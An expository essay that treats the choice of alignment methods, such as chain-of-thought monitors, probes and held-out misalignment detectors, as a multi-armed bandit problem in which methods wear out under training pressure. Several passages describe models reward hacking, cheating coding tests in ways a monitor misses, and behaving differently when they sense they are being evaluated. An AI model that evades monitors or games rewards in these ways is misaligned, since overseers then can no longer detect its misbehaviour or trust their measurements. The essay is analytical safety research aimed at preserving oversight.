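# Alignment methods that stop working when models are trained against them: stochastic, adversarial and strategic models of method choice

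## Background: alignment methods, training pressure and the bandit problem

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, or for checking whether it does. Examples include rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly, and running a second program, called a monitor, that reads the model's work and flags misbehaviour. Some of these methods become less reliable when developers train models against them. A model rewarded for avoiding the monitor's flags may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave without being flagged, which we call evasion.

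A developer who chooses alignment methods for one model after another is repeatedly choosing among options whose value is uncertain. Mathematicians have studied this kind of choice since the 1930s as the multi-armed bandit problem. Its several versions differ mainly in what determines the payoffs, and it is not obvious which version describes alignment methods.

### Reward, reasoning and ways of checking a model

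The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and can also act, for example by running code. Developers first train them to imitate enormous quantities of human writing, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The procedure takes no account of why an attempt scored well, so the model can learn behaviour its developers didn't intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

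Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers often reward only the final result, so the only direct training pressure on the reasoning is to help produce a good answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the reasoning can then be informative. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. On hard enough tasks, they have to, because a standard language model passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each word, and only the written text can carry a result from the late layers back to the early ones. A long enough sequence of steps must therefore pass through the text, though the text may still leave out relevant information.

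A monitor is a person or program, today often another language model, that reads a model's actions, its reasoning or both, and flags misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the evidence it has. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats it as a property of both the monitor and the model, so a more capable monitor raises it and a model with less readable reasoning lowers it. The accompanying technical paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores it as the true positive rate (the share of bad cases flagged) times the true negative rate (the share of good cases not flagged), so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

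A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside it while it runs, and estimates whether some property such as deception is present. How well a probe appears to perform depends heavily on how many false alarms its user will tolerate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents scored 0.979 out of 1 at ranking falsifying runs above innocent ones. It detected 56.8% of the falsifying runs with a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, but only 18.9% when that rate was limited to 1%.

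### Observing with a measure and training on it

Suppose a model writes programs and earns reward whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. It cheats in 200 of every 1,000 submissions by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. A monitor checks the submissions and flags 160 of the 200 cheats and 16 of the 800 honest programs. As long as the developer only reads the flags, 10 of every 11 are correct.

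Now the developer adds a penalty to the reward for each flag the monitor raises. After further training, the monitor raises 28 flags per 1,000 submissions instead of 176. The model may now cheat in only 10 of those submissions while the monitor works as well as before, which would produce 8 true flags and about 20 false ones. Or the model may still cheat in 200, but in forms of which the monitor catches only 6%, which would produce 12 true flags and 16 false ones. The total penalty is the same in both cases, so the reward does not favour honesty over evasion. The score in *Monitoring Monitorability* would be 0.78 for the monitor in the first case and 0.06 in the second, but to compute it the developer needs another way to know which submissions were cheats. A held-out detector, which the developer uses only to check the model and never to train or select it, serves this purpose.

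The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* works through a similar case for whole models. A developer has a list of training ideas, of which one in ten yields an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a slight change to a misaligned model is enough to turn a fail into a pass. If the developer trains each model to pass the test, the post estimates that a passing model still has only a 10% chance of being aligned, but acknowledges that this is a judgement about how training tends to go. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule, since prior odds of 10 to 90 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 90 to 10 give even odds. However, only 18% of models pass, so the developer must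 train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the arithmetic and disputes the general lesson. Training on a test makes it a worse test, but it may also make more of the models good. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

$$\text{odds}(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds}(\text{aligned})$$

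and training can move both factors. In the example above, the held-back test has a ratio of 9. If training on it drives the ratio down to 1, the developer breaks even only if the same training lifts the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. That is a lot to ask of a test that models can pass by a slight change, and less to ask of one that shapes a model early, before it has the ability to pass without being aligned. The reply also doubts that the training ideas are independent draws. If they share their flaws, each failure is bad news about the rest of the list.

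Training pressure is the push on a model's behaviour when a measure is part of the reward or helps to select models. The definition includes selection because real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than redrawing at random until something passes. This puts some pressure on the measure, though *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* notes that in ordinary machine learning it does much less harm than training on the measure.

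Developers can also apply training pressure by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding pleasant final answers may reshape the chain of thought, since the same weights produce both. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a more direct mistake. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had been reading chains of thought that the company meant only to observe. This affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI's checks found no substantial loss of monitorability. The reviewer mostly agreed, but objected that the checks could have missed a weak effect, which might still add up over so much training.

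### The bandit problem

The bandit problem is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of them that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has K arms and T rounds. In each round the chooser picks one arm, receives a payoff between 0 and 1, and doesn't learn what the other arms would have paid. Choosing the arm that looks best therefore means giving up a chance to learn about the others.

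Regret measures how well the chooser did. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, write v<sub>i,t</sub> for the payoff of arm i in round t and I<sub>t</sub> for the arm chosen in that round, and define

$$\text{regret} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{i,t} \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{I_t,t}$$

Regret is the total payoff from the best single arm minus the total the chooser collected. If one arm always has a payoff of 0.7 and another always has a payoff of 0.5, a chooser who takes the worse arm in three out of ten rounds has a regret of 0.6. The formula uses the payoffs as they occurred, so it does not account for what an arm's payoffs would have been if the chooser had used it all along. This omission matters when using an arm changes payoffs.

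When each arm's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, even a simple strategy does well. Slivkins proves that a chooser who tries each of K arms a set number of times, then stays with the one that had the highest average payoff, can keep expected regret over T rounds to the order of T<sup>2/3</sup>(K log T)<sup>1/3</sup>. This grows more slowly than T, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof depends on the early trials being representative of later payoffs.

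In the alignment version of the bandit problem, each arm is an alignment method, each round is one use of a method, and the payoff is how well the method works in that round. For a monitor, the payoff could be the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Regret is the total payoff the chooser lost by not using the best method in every round.

An important difference from the bandit problem is that a gambler sees the true payoff, while a developer sees only a measurement of it. In the code monitor example, the measurement was the number of flags, which fell by the same amount whether the method was succeeding or failing. A method therefore has both a true payoff and a measured one, and training pressure can make them diverge.

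### Four reasons why a measured payoff changes

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in frontier models. Such a decline can have any of four causes.

1. Noise. The method works as well as before and the measurement came out differently. OpenAI's 2025 study trained each model in a series of sizes only once, and one of them sat well off the trend, possibly by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released a filtering procedure because noise dominated some of the individual test cases.
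2. Growth in capability. The models have become more able, and the method suits them better or worse for that reason alone. The effect can go either way. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that probes for deceptive answers did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason. In the other direction, OpenAI puts the lower monitorability of its Astra model down to capability and not to direct pressure on the chain of thought, according to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*.
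3. Use. Developers trained on the method or selected models by it, and this wore it down, as in the example of the code monitor. A method that nobody applies in this way is safe from this cause, however much time passes.
4. Response. The model behaves differently because it registers the measure. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. No one need have trained on those particular tests for this to happen.

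The causes overlap in practice. A more capable model is better able to respond to a method, and using the method in training may teach it to do so. In principle, developers can still separate the causes by making a different comparison for each. Noise should average out when the developer repeats the measurement, including on fresh training runs. An effect of capability should appear across successive models even if the method played no part in their training. To isolate the effect of use, the developer would train two otherwise identical models, one with the measure in its reward and one without. A response should show up within a single finished model, as a difference between occasions when it has signs of being tested and occasions when it has none. Developers have the resources to run some of these comparisons on small models, but few on the largest.

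### Three choosers

A training run is the fastest chooser. It repeatedly updates the model towards whatever behaviour the reward scored highly. It chooses among behaviours, with the methods already fixed, but it can also choose among methods if the developer lets it shift weight among several monitors during training. It gets a vast amount of feedback, but only on measured payoff. The Redwood reviewer guesses that reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking may have involved ten trillion tokens (word fragments).

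A developer chooses more slowly, perhaps once per model or per stage of training. Korbak and colleagues list examples of these decisions: going back to an earlier saved version when monitorability drops during training, reconsidering a design whose reasoning people cannot read, or accepting a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. The developer has few rounds to learn from. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* describes a hypothetical case in which each run costs $10 billion and an organisation is willing to throw away only several. Developers can also try out methods on cheaper models and keep those that do well against a detector. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this practice is more useful when the detector is more robust. Each such choice applies slight selection pressure against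 the detector, which over many models may make it less reliable even if it was never part of any reward.

A research field is slower still, and no one is in charge of it, so its choice of methods is the sum of what many groups decide to work on. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts partly to set their own institute's research priorities, and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. A field has an advantage over the single gambler in the bandit problem, because groups publish their results and so learn how well methods they did not try have worked. Unlike training against a method, studying it does not directly make it less effective. It may do so indirectly, since *Astra is hard to monitor* raises the possibility that the text on which new models train now contains many accounts of AI companies monitoring chains of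 thought.

For any of these choosers, the theory offers several models of where payoffs come from. Payoffs may come from fixed distributions, in which case measured payoffs change only because of noise. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) recommends this model for settings that are random but stable. Payoffs may also drift over time, as growth in capability would suggest, or fall as an arm is used. An adversary may set them, an assumption that *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) traces to the problem of playing an unknown game against an opponent. Or, as in the model of Braverman and colleagues, each arm may belong to an agent with its own interests, which decides how much of the payoff to pass on. A training run, a developer and a field could each face a different one of these situations. A strategy with good guarantees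 under one model can do badly under another, so the choice of strategy depends on which model fits the chooser.

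## Simulations of research communities, which assume fixed payoffs

Philosophers of science use the bandit problem to simulate how research communities choose between rival theories or methods. Each scientist is a gambler who can watch some of the other gamblers play. Alignment researchers form such a community, so these simulations are a natural place to start. Nearly all the simulations assume that each arm has a fixed success rate.

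### The model

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal devised the original model in 1998 to study how people learn from their neighbours. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) applied it to science. Scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method that currently looks better to them, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to in a network. Nobody tries a method that looks worse just to learn about it. This assumption is strong but defensible, because a scientist who explores risks worse results, while everyone else gets the information without taking that risk.

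Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each such result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds. Once all four have heard both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate has fallen to 0.46, so they all use the old treatment. That teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two disappointing results is 16% even though the new treatment is better. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

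In a more general version from 2010, the scientists know neither success rate in advance. Each scientist's belief about a method is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and they work like counts of past successes and failures. After n trials with s successes, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s, so the scientist's estimate is

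$$\text{estimated success rate} = \frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

A scientist who starts with α = 1 and β = 3 has an estimate of 0.25, and eight successes in 12 trials raise it to 0.56. A scientist who starts with α = 100 and β = 300 has the same initial estimate, but the same results raise it only to 0.26, so large starting numbers represent stubbornness. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017), which later tested the model, describes the original settings: each scientist draws the starting numbers at random from between 0 and 4, and the simulation stops after 10,000 rounds. In each round a scientist tries one method 1,000 times. The two methods have success rates of 0.5 and 0.499.

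The formula gives every trial the same weight, however long ago it took place, which is right if success rates are fixed.

### Why sharing less can help

Zollman compared three networks of scientists. In the cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel is a cycle in which one scientist is also connected to everyone, and in the complete network all scientists see each other's results. The cycle settled on the better method most often and the complete network least often. With ten scientists and two methods whose success rates are 0.5 and 0.501, moving from the complete network to the cycle raises the chance of settling on the better method from about 0.89 to 0.97.

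As in the example of the four researchers, the reason is that a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once in a complete network, and the whole community may drop the better method together. Zollman found that about four times as many scientists switched methods after disappointing results in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. But good results also spread more slowly in sparse networks, so scientists in them take longer to reach the right answer. Simulations of every possible network of three to six scientists showed the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

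Bala and Goyal had already found a version of this effect in infinite populations. A community in which each person sees only the neighbours on either side is certain to find the better option, given mild assumptions about initial beliefs. This is no longer certain when the community also has a "royal family", a small group whom everyone can see. The number of connections seems to matter more than their unequal distribution, because the complete network, in which everyone has the same influence, did worse than the wheel.

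The history of peptic ulcer research motivated the 2010 version. In the late nineteenth century some doctors thought bacteria caused ulcers, and others suspected stomach acid. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory, but Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with success, but could not get the results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach in 1979, and Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it and fell ill. The field accepted the bacterial theory once others had replicated their work, about 30 years after dropping it. If fewer researchers had heard of Palmer's study,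 perhaps some would have kept looking for bacteria.

Stubbornness can have the same effect as ignorance. When scientists may start with values of α and β in the thousands, the complete network becomes the most reliable of the three, because no single run of bad luck can change everyone's mind. But scientists who are both stubborn and poorly connected often fail to agree within 10,000 rounds. Diversity of practice helps a community in this model if it lasts long enough for a fair test of each method and then ends. The model does not show whether this is also true when payoffs change. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) reports a similar result for simulated foraging groups, in which search was most efficient when differences between the foragers lasted for a while and then faded.

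### How far the result holds

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations, varying the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of scientists from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per round. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percentage points when the better method had a success rate of 0.51, and disappeared at rates of 0.525 and above. The advantage also shrank in larger communities. With 100 scientists and a rate of 0.501, the cycle succeeded in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

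So sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods are nearly equally good, the community is small or each round yields little data. Rosenstock and colleagues remark that sharing less data is an odd response to having too little of it. They think it is better to require more evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory, or to have some scientists keep testing the theory that looks worse.

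They also tested a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists do explore. Each of eight scientists uses the method with the best average so far, but with a small probability ε tries the other one. When ε was 0.05, the cycle did better than the complete network. When it was 0.35, the complete network did better, presumably because the scientists then explored enough even when they saw everyone's results. Both effects shrank as it became more obvious which method was better.

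Experiments with people have not settled whether more connections help a group. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) contrasts simulations by Lazer and Friedman, in which sparse networks did better on complex problems, with an experiment by Mason and Watts, in which well-connected groups earned more even on such problems. Later work by Barkoczi and Galesic suggests that the answer depends on how people learn from each other. Zollman has also become more cautious, concluding in a recent survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, that even the question of whether more connections are good or bad has no unequivocal answer.

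This weakens the case for restricting communication among alignment researchers. The original effect depends on success rates that differ by one part in a thousand, but the code monitor's two possible scores were far apart. A community that could measure a difference that large would not need to restrict communication to protect itself from a run of bad luck.

### Ways to keep several methods in use for a while

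Mild confirmation bias and moderate distrust between groups also preserve diversity in the simulations, as does a small group that reads everyone's results but withholds its own. That group finds the better method more often than the others do, because the others have less evidence and so explore for longer, and it can learn from what they find. An AI company that studied published work on alignment methods but kept its own results private could gain in the same way. But few people would recommend distrust or secrecy as research policy, and stronger bias or distrust can split a community permanently.

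Funding bodies can give most of their money to the methods that look best and reserve a smaller share for the rest, which is roughly equivalent to exploring with probability ε. Where experts disagree about which methods are promising, a lottery weighted towards the favourites would spread the money without requiring the experts to agree. Funders may also need to compensate researchers who take on unpopular work, since those researchers are less likely to make a discovery. Requiring companies to share their results would remove the advantage of withholding them.

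Temporary isolation can also be useful. To produce its image of a black hole, the Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams work separately on the same data with different methods and compare their images only at the end. The teams' agreement was stronger evidence because none could have copied another's mistake. Isolation preserved diversity in the tests rather than in the theories. Alignment researchers could similarly have separate groups evaluate the same method without seeing each other's results.

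Some simulations in this literature include an adversary, but it is one of the scientists and does not control the payoffs of the arms. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which biased agents try to persuade the community of their own view. Well-connected communities do better than sparse ones in that model. Companies can also exert influence without faking anything, by funding honest scientists whose methods tend to give answers that suit the company. In all these cases the better method remains better, and the adversary affects only what other scientists learn about it. In contrast, a model that learns to evade a monitor lowers the true payoff of using the monitor.

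### When success rates change

Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and idealizations in agent-based models of scientific interaction*, dropped the assumption of fixed success rates. They reasoned that scientists who pursue a good theory get better at finding support for it, while those who pursue a bad one find less and less. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, a companion paper from 2018, give the exact rule. Every 100 rounds, a theory's success rate p changes to

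$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \frac{p^{*} - p}{1000}$$

where p<sup>*</sup> is 1 for the better theory and 0 for the worse one. The rates start at 0.5 and 0.499. After the first change they are about 0.5005 and 0.4985, and by round 100,000, the longest that any simulation could run, they would be about 0.82 and 0.18. In some simulations a theory's rate takes an extra step of the same kind when a scientist working on it hears of unexpectedly good results for the rival.

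Every community eventually finds the better theory because the gap keeps growing, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long this took. They simulated communities of 4 to 11 scientists, with 10,000 runs per scenario. The cycle beat the complete network only if scientists switched as soon as the other theory looked at all better. Its advantage disappeared or reversed if they waited until the rival had looked better for ten rounds, or if they ignored differences of less than 0.1. In runs that resembled the ulcer case, where a community settled on the wrong theory for a time, communities connected in a cycle did spend less time in error. But making scientists slower to switch could help more than changing the network.

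With this kind of change, the theory that starts out better stays better, so a community that has made a mistake only has to wait for the evidence to become overwhelming. Alignment methods might change differently. The best method might become worse than its rival, perhaps because developers have used it so much, and a chooser who gives all past trials equal weight would be slow to notice. Payoffs that fall with use have a separate theory.

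Suppose that an arm has produced 800 successes in 1,000 trials when its true success rate drops from 0.8 to 0.3. A rival arm has a known rate of 0.6. The chooser stays with the first arm until its average falls below 0.6. After m more trials, the expected average over all the data is below 0.6 when

$$\frac{800 + 0.3m}{1000 + m} < 0.6, \quad \text{that is, when } m > \frac{200}{0.3} \approx 667$$

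A chooser who averages only the last 100 trials switches much sooner. Each new trial replaces an old one and lowers the expected number of successes among the 100 by 0.5, so the average falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in about 40 trials. A chooser loses 0.3 successes for each trial spent on the worse arm, which adds up to about 200 successes for the first chooser and 12 for the second.

After 1,000 trials the first chooser is in the same position as a scientist who started with α = 800 and β = 200, so a long record of success makes a chooser as slow to change its mind as a strong initial belief does. Pooling data does not reduce the number of further trials each scientist needs. Ten scientists who have each made 1,000 trials and share all their results need 6,667 more between them, still 667 each.

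Forgetting old results also makes small differences harder to detect. An average over 100 trials of a method with a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, which is 50 times the difference between the two methods in the original simulations. A chooser would need about half a million trials of each method to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to the size of the difference itself. A short memory therefore suits large, sudden changes while a long one suits small, permanent differences, so a developer who doesn't know which situation applies can't choose a memory length that is best for both.

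Alexander (2013), in *Preferential attachment and the search for successful theories*, departed from the fixed model in another way, by letting the set of available theories change over time. A standard form of reinforcement learning could not find the best theory in a reasonable time, but learning that discounted the past could do so when combined with a tendency to copy others.

The delay also appears in simulations where scientists can learn about an arm without choosing it. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated 16 scientists weighing an old theory of combustion, in which burning releases a substance called phlogiston, against the oxygen theory. For the first 80 rounds, materials lost mass when they burned, as the phlogiston theory predicts, and after that they gained mass. The community moved to the oxygen theory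 only after a delay, because the new observations first had to outweigh the old theory's accumulated support.

In another of their experiments, half the scientists observed only how much gas a burning material took up, and half observed only its change in mass. The gas observers continued to favour phlogiston even when the two groups exchanged each theory's predictions. They came to favour oxygen once the mass observers also shared how strongly they favoured it. More sharing helped here, and it could not have cut off the supply of evidence, because observations arrived regardless of what anyone believed. In a bandit problem, a chooser observes only the arm in use, so it will eventually notice that this arm has become worse but may never learn that an abandoned arm has become better.

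In all of these simulations the scientists see real successes and failures, though sometimes with noise. Suppose instead that the failing arm in the example above is a monitor whose true payoff has dropped to 0.3 while its measured payoff remains at 0.8. The chooser who remembers everything and the chooser who remembers 100 trials will both keep using it indefinitely. Sharing more results among colleagues won't help if they all rely on the same measurement. Someone would have to check the monitor in another way, for example with a held-out detector.

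## Theorems on payoffs that drift or fall with use

A chooser that relies on its whole record is slow to notice when an arm gets worse. Simulations can measure that delay in particular cases, while theorems can show the minimum that any chooser must lose and which strategies come close to it. These results depend on whether payoffs drift over time regardless of what the chooser does, or fall because the chooser uses the arm.

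### Payoffs that drift within a budget

If payoffs could change without limit, the past would be no guide to the next round and no strategy would help. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore limit the total amount of change. Between each round and the next, they take the largest change in any arm's expected payoff, and add these up over all T rounds:

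$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left| \mu_{k,t+1} - \mu_{k,t} \right|$$

Here μ<sub>k,t</sub> is the expected payoff of arm k in round t. If one arm's expected payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the others don't change, V is 0.5, whether the fall is gradual or sudden.

They compare the chooser with someone who knows the best arm in every round and can switch freely, which is a stricter standard than the best single arm. For any strategy, some pattern of change within the budget V causes a regret of at least the order of

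$$(KV)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

where K is the number of arms. With fixed payoffs, regret need only grow like the square root of T. Over a million rounds, T<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000 and the square root is 1,000, so even a small, constant budget makes the problem much harder in the long run. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does regret, and the average loss per round never shrinks. Slowing the drift helps less than one might hope. Halving the change per round reduces the bound on the loss per round by only about a fifth, because of the cube root.

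The proof divides the rounds into batches. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is slightly better than the others. If a batch has Δ rounds and the advantage is about 1/√Δ, the chooser can't reliably find the better arm before the batch ends, and what it learns doesn't help in the next batch. The chooser loses more in total when batches are shorter, but shorter batches also use up the budget faster. The budget allows batches as short as about (T/V)<sup>2/3</sup> rounds.

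A strategy that nearly achieves the bound works on the same timescale. It runs a standard bandit algorithm in batches of rounds and restarts it from scratch after each batch. With two arms and 1,000 rounds, the recommended batch length is 112 rounds for a budget of 1 and 28 rounds for a budget of 8.

A chooser needs to forget old observations because they may describe payoffs that have since changed, and exploring more does not make up for keeping them. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) considers a chooser that keeps all its data, usually takes the arm with the best average, and sometimes tries an arm at random. One arm always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. If the chooser tried the second arm 50 times in the first half, it must try it another 50 times in the second half before that arm's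 average reaches 0.5. More exploration produces new evidence faster, but it also leaves more old evidence to outweigh. At any rate of exploration, such a chooser can have regret of at least T/8 over T rounds, even if payoffs change only once.

Using only a fixed window of recent rounds avoids this problem but can increase regret. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a standard strategy of this kind has worst-case regret of at least order T<sup>2/3</sup> for every window length, even if payoffs change at most once, because no single length suits both small, lasting differences and sudden changes. Other strategies keep regret close to the square root of T when payoffs change at most once.

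### Payoffs that fall with use

Besbes and colleagues assume that payoffs do not depend on the chooser's past choices. Under this assumption, any fall in an arm's payoff is restless decay, which happens whether or not the arm is used. For example, a monitor may become less accurate as models grow more capable. In rested decay, an arm's payoff falls only when the chooser uses it, as when a monitor becomes less accurate because developers put it in the reward.

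In *Rotting Bandits*, Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) assume that μ<sub>i</sub>(n), the expected payoff of arm i on its nth use, never rises as n increases. The curve can otherwise have any shape. A chooser who knows all the curves should always take the arm with the highest current payoff.

This follows from listing each arm's payoffs in order of use. Each list runs from high to low, and using an arm means taking the next number from its list. No plan for T rounds can collect more than the T largest numbers across all the lists. Always taking the largest available number collects exactly those, because no number comes after a smaller one on its list. The order in which the arms are used doesn't change the total, because an arm's next payoff stays the same while other arms are used.

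Suppose a developer trains ten models in turn, using one of two methods for each. Method A detects 90% of cases of misbehaviour at first, and its detection rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the developer trains on it. Method B always detects 60%. The payoff in each round is the detection rate of the method used.

| How the developer chooses | Uses of A | Uses of B | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
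| By current value | 3 | 7 | 6.6 |
| By the last payoff seen, leaving A once it is below 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| By A's running average, leaving A once it falls to 0.6 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 |
| B every time | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| A every time | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |

A developer who chooses by current value uses A while its payoffs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then switches to B. A developer who goes by A's running average stays much longer, because that average takes seven uses to fall to 0.6, by which time A's latest payoff is 0.3. A's total payoff over those seven rounds is the same as B's would have been, so the developer has lost all the benefit of A's good start.

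A developer who always used B, the best single method, would have no regret by that standard, despite missing 0.6 of the available payoff. Research on decaying arms therefore measures regret against the best sequence of choices.

The last row also shows the result if A's measured detection rate stays at 0.9 while its true rate falls. All the guarantees below assume that the chooser observes true payoffs plus random noise that averages out.

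### Estimating a payoff that is falling

When payoffs are noisy, the latest one is an unreliable guide, and an average over many uses is out of date. Levine and colleagues average the payoffs from a fixed number of each arm's most recent uses. They tested this on two arms over 30,000 rounds. One had an expected payoff of 0.5 throughout, while the other's was 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that. A chooser who went by the full average would need 37,500 further uses to notice that the second arm had become worse, more than the whole experiment contained. Their method had less regret than three standard algorithms in all 100 runs.

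Two of those algorithms also discount old data, but based on how many rounds have passed. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019) explain in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* that such algorithms keep returning to arms they haven't tried for a while, in case these have changed. Under rested decay an unused arm hasn't changed, so these visits are wasted. A window should then cover an arm's last few uses, however long ago they were.

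The length of the window still matters, and the 2019 paper avoids having to fix it. Its algorithm uses every arm once, then goes through these steps in each round:

1. Compare the arms by their last payoff alone, and set aside any that fall short of the best by more than a threshold.
2. Compare the remaining arms by the average of their last two payoffs, then their last three, and so on, setting aside more arms at each step.
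3. Stop when the window covers every payoff so far from one of the remaining arms, and use that arm.

For a window of h payoffs in round t, the threshold is

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{10 \ln t}{h}}$$

where σ measures the noise. If σ is 0.1, then in round 1,000 the threshold is about 1.66 for a single payoff and 0.17 for an average of 100. Short windows therefore remove only arms that have become drastically worse, and longer ones detect smaller differences. The method relies on payoffs never rising. An average of past payoffs may then overrate a worn arm, but noise aside it can't underrate a good one.

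Seznec and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

$$13\sigma\left(\sqrt{KT} + K\right)\sqrt{\ln T} + 2KL$$

where L bounds both the arms' starting payoffs and the largest fall from one use to the next. The method of Levine and colleagues has a guarantee of the order of K<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>. The new one grows roughly like the square root of KT, as in the best guarantees for fixed payoffs, so decay with use makes learning hardly any harder in the long run.

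A developer may make too few choices for the long-run guarantee to be useful. With two methods, ten rounds and σ = 0.1, the formula's bound on regret is more than 12, but the most anyone could collect in the ten-round example was 6.6. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is less than 0.06 per round. So the theorem could be informative about a training run that shifts weight among several monitors thousands of times, but not about a company that picks a method once per model.

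### When one method wears out and another fades

A developer may not know whether a method decays with use or with time. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that handles either case. For each arm, it computes the average over every possible window, adds a margin for noise to each average, and takes the lowest result as the arm's estimate. It then uses the arm with the highest estimate. If all the arms decay with use, or all decay with time, its regret is close to the best achievable, even when neither the budget nor the number of rounds is given in advance.

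The same paper proves that no algorithm can do this when one arm decays with use and the other with time. The proof needs just two arms, without noise. The arm that decays with time gives a reward of 0.5 in the first half of the rounds and 0 afterwards. The other arm gives a reward of 1, which either stays the same forever or drops to 0 after T/2 uses.

Suppose there are 100 rounds. If the better arm lasts, the chooser should use it every time and collect 100. If it will wear out after 50 uses, the chooser should collect 25 from the fading arm in the first half and 50 from the better arm in the second, for a total of 75. A chooser who always took the highest current payoff would use up the better arm in the first half and collect only 50 in total, because the fading arm would pay nothing by then.

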